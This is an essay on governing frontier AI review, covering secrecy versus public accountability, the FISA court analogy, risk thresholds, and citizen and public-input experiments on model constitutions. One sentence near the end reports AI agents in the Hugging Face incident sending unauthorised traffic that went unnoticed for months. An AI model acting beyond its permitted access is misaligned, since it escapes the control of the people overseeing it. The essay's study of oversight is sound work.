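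Every vote would go on the record with signed reasons, and any member could publish a dissent. Any two members could order a second team to examine a model before the council decided. Some members would probably write dissents for a political audience, and others might accept a vague finding to avoid a dissent. The right to dissent also would not help if all nine members held the same mistaken belief. Outsiders would have to notice the mistake, which they could do only if they saw enough of the evidence.

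## How could a council answer to the public while keeping secrets?

If a council published all its evidence, rivals could copy companies' training methods and attackers could exploit weaknesses in their models, but if it published none, the public would have to trust its findings without being able to check them. The more a council sees, the harder it is to explain a finding without giving secrets away. METR had this problem at Anthropic, where it could publish its conclusions but not most of its best evidence.

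In 2026, American officials chose to publish almost nothing about their system for testing models.

### Rules the public could not read

The executive order of June 2026 promised developers a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to their models. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the order classified the tests of hacking ability and the threshold for which models the framework covers, but not the framework itself. Officials finished the framework around the start of August but refused to publish it. One official told The Next Web that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

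Officials explained the framework to only a handful of companies, a source told Fortune (2026). The source added that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", which reportedly determine which models qualify. A small developer without access to the briefing therefore could not tell whether its next model would qualify, or argue that the definitions favoured its larger rivals.

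The government also published less about its results. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre, then known as CAISI, sees far more than the public does. Developers frequently give it models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to its parent agency (NIST, 2026). Gizmodo, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that officials told the centre in June to stop publishing its reviews while they carried out the order.

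Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explains that the group also wanted to know which companies took part and what legal authority the government was relying on. On 30 October, the government replied that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in all, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list:

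- The framework itself is seven pages long. The government cited national security, among other grounds.
- A draft executive order, also seven pages, is the record the government identified as covering its legal authority. It claimed privileges that protect internal deliberation and legal advice.
- The other 28 records are messages telling developers which "trusted partners" could use a model before its release. The government said the names came from companies' confidential customer lists.

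There is a reasonable case for some of this secrecy. The Next Web points out that published criteria would tell sophisticated adversaries what the government does and doesn't check. Developers could also train their models to pass a test they had seen. But these reasons apply mainly to the tests. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, accepts that officials should protect details that would help an attacker, but sees no justification for hiding the definition of a covered model or the general criteria. That seems right. The case for hiding the legal authority is even weaker, because a foreign hacker gains nothing from learning which statute the government relies on.

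More than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. Freedom-of-information requests are a poor substitute for a duty to publish. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA’s Frontier* reports a record backlog, and one department took an average of 171 days to answer even simple requests. Developers could release several generations of a model before a court decided whether the public could read the rules for the first.

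### A court that worked in secret

The US Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978, after investigations exposed illegal spying on Americans. The court works largely in secret. Its judges see classified evidence and decide whether the government may monitor suspected spies and terrorists. No president can dismiss them, so on paper they are better protected than the members of almost any AI council would be.

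By the end of 2012, the court had received almost 34,000 applications and rejected about a dozen. The low rejection rate understates the court's scrutiny, because the judges and their staff sent many applications back for changes. When the court kept track for three months in 2013, it found that about a quarter of applications had changed substantially.

The court's handling of telephone records is more worrying. From May 2006, it let the National Security Agency (NSA) collect the records of millions of Americans' calls. The law allowed the government to obtain records that were relevant to an investigation, and the judges accepted that practically everyone's records could be relevant. Fourteen judges between them approved the programme 34 times. The public learned how the court had interpreted the law only when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of its orders in June 2013. The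 court first explained its reasoning in a full opinion that August. In 2015, an ordinary appeals court heard both sides and ruled that the law had never authorised the programme.

The judges also depended on the government for their facts. In 2009, they learned that the NSA had been checking incoming records against a list of 17,835 telephone numbers, only 1,935 of which met the required standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that a critical safeguard had "never functioned effectively". In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications the court had approved to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

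An AI council with full insight could check the facts for itself, which would remove one of these weaknesses. But its closed hearings would still tend to be one-sided. The company would argue for its model and nobody would speak for the people the model might harm, just as the surveillance court heard the government's lawyers but nobody representing the people under surveillance.

Congress reformed the court in 2015. The government must now publish a version of each significant opinion, with the secrets removed if necessary, and judges can ask outside lawyers with security clearance to argue against the government in novel cases. In 2017, the court denied 26 of 1,614 applications in full and another 50 in part. Some of the increase in denials came from a new way of counting, so it isn't proof that the reforms made the judges stricter.

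A council should have both reforms from the beginning. It may need to keep the facts of a case secret for a while, but it should always publish its interpretation of the law. The telephone programme survived for seven years largely because nobody outside the system could challenge the legal interpretation behind it. The White House has created the same problem by withholding its account of the legal authority for model testing.

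### Who should decide how much risk to accept?

Experts have a good claim to decide questions of fact, such as how likely a model is to help someone make a biological weapon, but no special claim to decide questions of value. If a model would probably speed up medical research but carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe, a biologist is no better qualified than a bus driver to say whether people should accept that chance. Experts also have no special claim to decide what a company should teach a model about abortion or religion.

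The political scientist Robert Dahl argued against rule by experts, which he called guardianship, in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He accepted that specialists knew far more than voters about warheads, but nuclear strategy also involved moral choices, and he argued that technical knowledge gave nobody the authority to make them. The philosopher David Estlund summarizes the objection: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

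AI companies already face this objection. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, in the *California Law Review*, objects that a team in San Francisco determined the values of a model that operates in dozens of countries. It adds that a thorough constitution makes matters worse by appearing to settle questions that should remain open to public debate. A council that approved constitutions would move those decisions to a different group of experts without answering the objection.

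The usual answer is that elected politicians can set the aims and review the results while experts choose the means. Britain does this with embryo research, where Parliament set the 14-day limit and left individual licences to the regulator. This arrangement works only if the aims are specific. If a law requires a council to prevent "unreasonable" risks, the legislature has left the hardest decision, which risks are unreasonable, to the council.

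Facts and values are also difficult to separate. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists who accept a hypothesis must decide how much evidence is enough, and that this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. A council would make this kind of choice whenever it set a pass mark. Suppose that 10 models in every 100 are dangerous and that the council can choose between two pass marks for the same test:

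| Pass mark | Dangerous models blocked, of 10 | Safe models blocked, of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 9 | 18 |
| Lenient | 7 | 9 |

The strict mark stops two more dangerous models but blocks nine more safe ones. It is the better choice only if releasing a dangerous model is more than 4.5 times as bad as blocking a safe one. Experts can estimate the numbers in the table, but they can't work out from them how much worse one error is than the other. A legislature could debate that question in public without seeing any secrets, and the council could then set its pass mark to match the legislature's answer.

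*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process for writing the constitution of a national AI model, including a useful way to sort disagreements. The process would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. Underdetermined means that the document deliberately leaves the matter to be worked out in use. A provision would count as contested only if the disagreement survived informed discussion, belonged to a recognisable group rather than a few individuals, and concerned values. Disputes that evidence could resolve would go back to the experts.

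### What to publish, and when

Beltoft and colleagues propose printing the minority's version of each contested provision in the constitution alongside the majority's, with equal standing. The same people would draft both, because a separate team might write the minority's version badly. Over time, the record would also help outsiders detect capture, since they could see if one group lost on every revision and ask why.

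A council could treat its decisions about models in the same way. Even if a dissent contained secrets, the council could publish the vote and the general reason for the disagreement. If it reported that two of nine members thought a model's deception tests were inadequate, it would reveal nothing about the model's training, but journalists and legislators would know what to ask about.

Beltoft and colleagues also simulated their process with people who tried to corrupt the constitution. The constitution remained stable when half the citizens had bad intentions, provided that three quarters of the committee making the decisions had good intentions. On a council of nine, that would mean seven members. The result is reassuring about hostile members of the public but not about a captured council, because the simulation assumes that most of the committee is honest.

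For the secrets themselves, the simplest tool is a time limit. Both companies in the evaluator pilots kept broad rights to redact, but most secrets lose their value eventually. Google's security researchers, for example, usually give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. A council could adopt a schedule such as this one:

| Material | When the council publishes it |
|---|---|
| Its interpretation of the law, definitions and procedures | Before it applies them |
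| Decisions, votes, and the general grounds for dissent | With each decision |
| A flaw in a model or its safeguards | After the company fixes it, or after 90 days unless the council extends the period |
| Evidence about training methods | After two years, unless the company justifies a longer period |
| Test questions | When the council retires the test |
| Instructions that would help someone build a weapon | Never |

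Companies would ask for extensions to the 90-day limit, and a cautious council would grant too many. The council should publish how many it grants and to whom. The limit also couldn't be automatic, because nobody can fix a flaw in every copy of an open-weight model.

### Legislators, judges and employees

A legislative committee with security clearance could see what the public can't, but its members may be barred from disclosing what they learn. Members of the Senate Intelligence Committee knew about the NSA's phone-records programme years before Snowden's leak. In 2011, two of them, Ron Wyden and Mark Udall, warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government was interpreting the law, but they couldn't reveal the interpretation. In March 2013, Wyden asked the director of national intelligence whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The director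 said no, and Wyden, who knew this was wrong, couldn't say so in public.

The committee overseeing a council would therefore need a practical way to publish material over the council's objections, perhaps by a two-thirds vote after hearing from the company. It would also need a right to regular reports, because an overseer who learns about decisions from the press will struggle to prevent them. In June, for example, a Republican senator wrote to the White House to ask about the order to CAISI to stop publishing after the press reported that CAISI had received it (Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026)).

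Courts can examine secret evidence in private, and companies would readily use them to challenge the council. If the council blocked a model, its developer would know its own secrets, have good lawyers and stand to lose a lot of money. It is much less clear who would sue if the council wrongly approved a dangerous model. The people at risk might not know about the decision, and an American court might reject their case because they hadn't yet been harmed. Judges would then hear many complaints that the council was too strict and few that it was too lenient, which could gradually make the council more lenient. A public advocate with full access to the file and the right to appeal against approvals would partly correct this imbalance.

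Employees are often the first to know that something has gone wrong, and American law protects them only in part. A 2016 law lets someone disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of the law, and training a dangerous model may be legal. California's SB 53 also covers serious dangers, but its main protections are for employees whose job is to assess or manage the gravest risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed a falsified test might not qualify.

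A council's founding law should protect any employee or contractor who takes a reasonable concern to the council, even if the conduct they report is legal. The council's own staff need the same protection when they take concerns to the legislative committee, because an inspector whose superiors ignore a finding would otherwise have to either stay silent or leak it.

### What happened when AI companies asked the public

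Questions of value need less secrecy, because a company can publish the principles it trains a model to follow without revealing how the training works. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that the public can understand and debate a model's values much more easily when they are written in a constitution than when they come from thousands of choices by anonymous crowd workers. Several companies have asked people what those values should be.

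In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The company's researchers turned the results into 75 principles, compared with the 58 Anthropic was using, according to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023). Anthropic said the values in the two sets overlapped by about 50%. The researchers then trained one model on each set. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that the model trained on the public's principles was less biased than the other on a standard test of social stereotypes and did about as well on language and mathematics.

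So public input did not produce a worse model. But the method avoided the hardest questions, because the researchers left out principles on which the groups disagreed. Participants were divided over whether a model should put the common good before individual liberty. The public also had no say in how Anthropic used the results. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it announced that it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights.

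OpenAI has also consulted the public. In June 2023, 1,000 Americans ranked their priorities for making AI safe, and OpenAI agreed in advance to consider and respond to the results. The participants wanted regulation and cared more about good governance than about any particular risk, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about its written rules for models. They largely agreed with the rules, and OpenAI made some changes where they didn't. OpenAI chose the changes itself, so the public advised the company but did not oversee it. The largest exercise was an ordinary opinion survey by Anthropic (2026), which asked nearly 52,000 Americans about their hopes and fears and found that 64% feared AI would cause job losses. Such findings help a legislature set priorities,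 but a council can't use them to decide what to do about a particular model.

The most recent experiment was meant to let people take part in more decisions than they have time for. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, had an AI agent interview each participant and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. The 746 American participants also tried two alternatives. In one, they themselves joined a discussion with AI agents. In the other, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote a policy on its own. In all three versions, the aim was to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities.

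People liked taking part themselves best, rating it 7.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for the agents and 6.1 for the single model. By that measure, the agents closed only a little over half of the gap between the single model and direct participation, but they closed 68% of it on a separate satisfaction questionnaire and 82% on perceived fairness.

The agents were also open to manipulation. In 5,947 discussions among agents representing simulated people, an agent had more influence over the result if it was told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its preferences in numbers. Agents that spoke later or were built on Claude also did better. A citizen who knew this could gain an advantage over one who didn't, and 80% of the human participants were moderately or extremely worried about this sort of manipulation.

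Anthis and colleagues suggest that AI agents acting for citizens could one day deliberate on private information that companies and governments can't share with the public. This would be an ingenious way to resolve the conflict over secrecy, but they did not test it. Citizens could not check whether their agents had used the secrets sensibly, and the agents would probably run on a model made by one of the companies under review. A jury of people would be slower but easier to trust. Its members would have to keep the information confidential, and could announce whether the council's reasons had persuaded them.

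### Frazier's council of 100 citizens

Frazier wants the public to decide rather than just be consulted. His People's AI Constitution Council would consist of 100 randomly chosen Americans serving two-year terms. After three months of training, they would choose three model constitutions from proposals by AI companies, research groups and any member of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. Some federal contracts would require the developer to train its model on one of the three. Developers could otherwise do as they liked, though Frazier expects many private customers to come to prefer the approved constitutions too.

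The plan avoids most of the secrecy problem, since constitutions and the arguments about them can be public. It also has more force than a survey. And a council chosen by lot doesn't need a high turnout, unlike Facebook's experiment with letting users vote on some of its policies, which Frazier says failed because of low turnout. In the last vote, in 2012, 88% of about 670,000 voters opposed the company's changes, but the result would have bound Facebook only if 30% of its roughly one billion users had voted.

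Ordinary people can handle difficult moral questions when they have time and good information. An assembly of 99 randomly chosen Irish citizens heard evidence on abortion for five months and recommended legalising it, and in 2018 about two thirds of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. Under Frazier's plan, though, voters would not make the final decision as they did in Ireland. A random sample of 100 can also misrepresent the country. If Americans split 54 to 46 on some question, the less popular side would hold a majority on the council about 18% of the time. Matching the members to the population by age, region and party would reduce this risk. It would be harder to correct for the fact that only some kinds of people can take on such a job for two years.

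The greater danger is that somebody else would steer the citizens. Frazier expects CAISI to play a central part in preparing their training, to analyse the candidate constitutions, and to recall the council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate. Experts in government and industry would write the training materials. The White House has since increased its control over CAISI, so a president could influence what the citizens heard without interfering with the lottery. The citizens should be able to call their own witnesses, including critics of the government and the companies.

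The council's choices might also matter less than they appear to. If companies submitted most of the serious candidates, the citizens might just approve three documents already in use. Somebody with access to the training records would also have to check that developers followed the constitution they adopted, so Frazier's citizen council and an expert inspectorate need each other.

Finally, the government might not honour the result. In 2020, 150 randomly chosen French citizens made 149 proposals on climate policy after President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on their work "without filter". He rejected three immediately, and his government weakened many others. A statute would bind an American president more firmly than a promise. But the US Constitution restricts who can appoint people to continuing federal posts with significant authority, and a court might hold that a lottery doesn't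 qualify. Congress could avoid this by having an official formally adopt the citizens' choices, but that official could refuse.

### Publishing who can say no

A proposal from October 2026 would ask companies for information that is much less sensitive than training data. In Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, the central complaint is that nobody outside a leading AI company can stop a dangerous project, and that it is often unclear who inside can. They want every company to answer three questions in public:

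- Who inside the organisation can stop a project, and who answers for letting it continue?
- Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An acceptable answer would include a named person, a date, a number that others could measure, and a power to stop that the company had used or tested under independent observation. A company that had never used or tested that power could say so. For the third question, each company would publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to complete a review defined in advance. Neither figure shows that a model is safe, but a growing backlog of unresolved findings would be a warning. The paper's example is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand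 its significance until an audit in July.

A small independent body would judge the answers and publish its reasons, with the company's reply printed unchanged beside them. It would have five to seven members, none from a company or fund it judges. It would not inspect models or certify them as safe. No contributor could provide more than 20% of its money. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the body to Sweden's Council on Legislation, whose senior judges publish their opinion of a proposed law before parliament votes. The judges can't stop the law, but a government that ignores their opinion has to do so openly.

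The proposal is modest enough to start easily, since a company could answer next week without giving a rival anything useful. But its modesty also limits what the body could find out. A body that only reads answers can tell that a name is missing, but not that the named person would lose their job for stopping a profitable model. Boeing, for example, could have named the employees it appointed to act for the FAA without revealing any such pressure on them. Three of the paper's four authors work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, an interest they disclose.

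A council with full insight could check whether the answers were true, for example by comparing the official list of who can stop a training run with the emails from the last time somebody tried. It could also borrow a rule the paper proposes for companies' own records, under which secrecy may cover a record's content but never its existence. The public would then know that the council had received a warning about a model, who decided to let the model proceed, and when the reasons would become available, even if the warning itself had to stay secret for two years.
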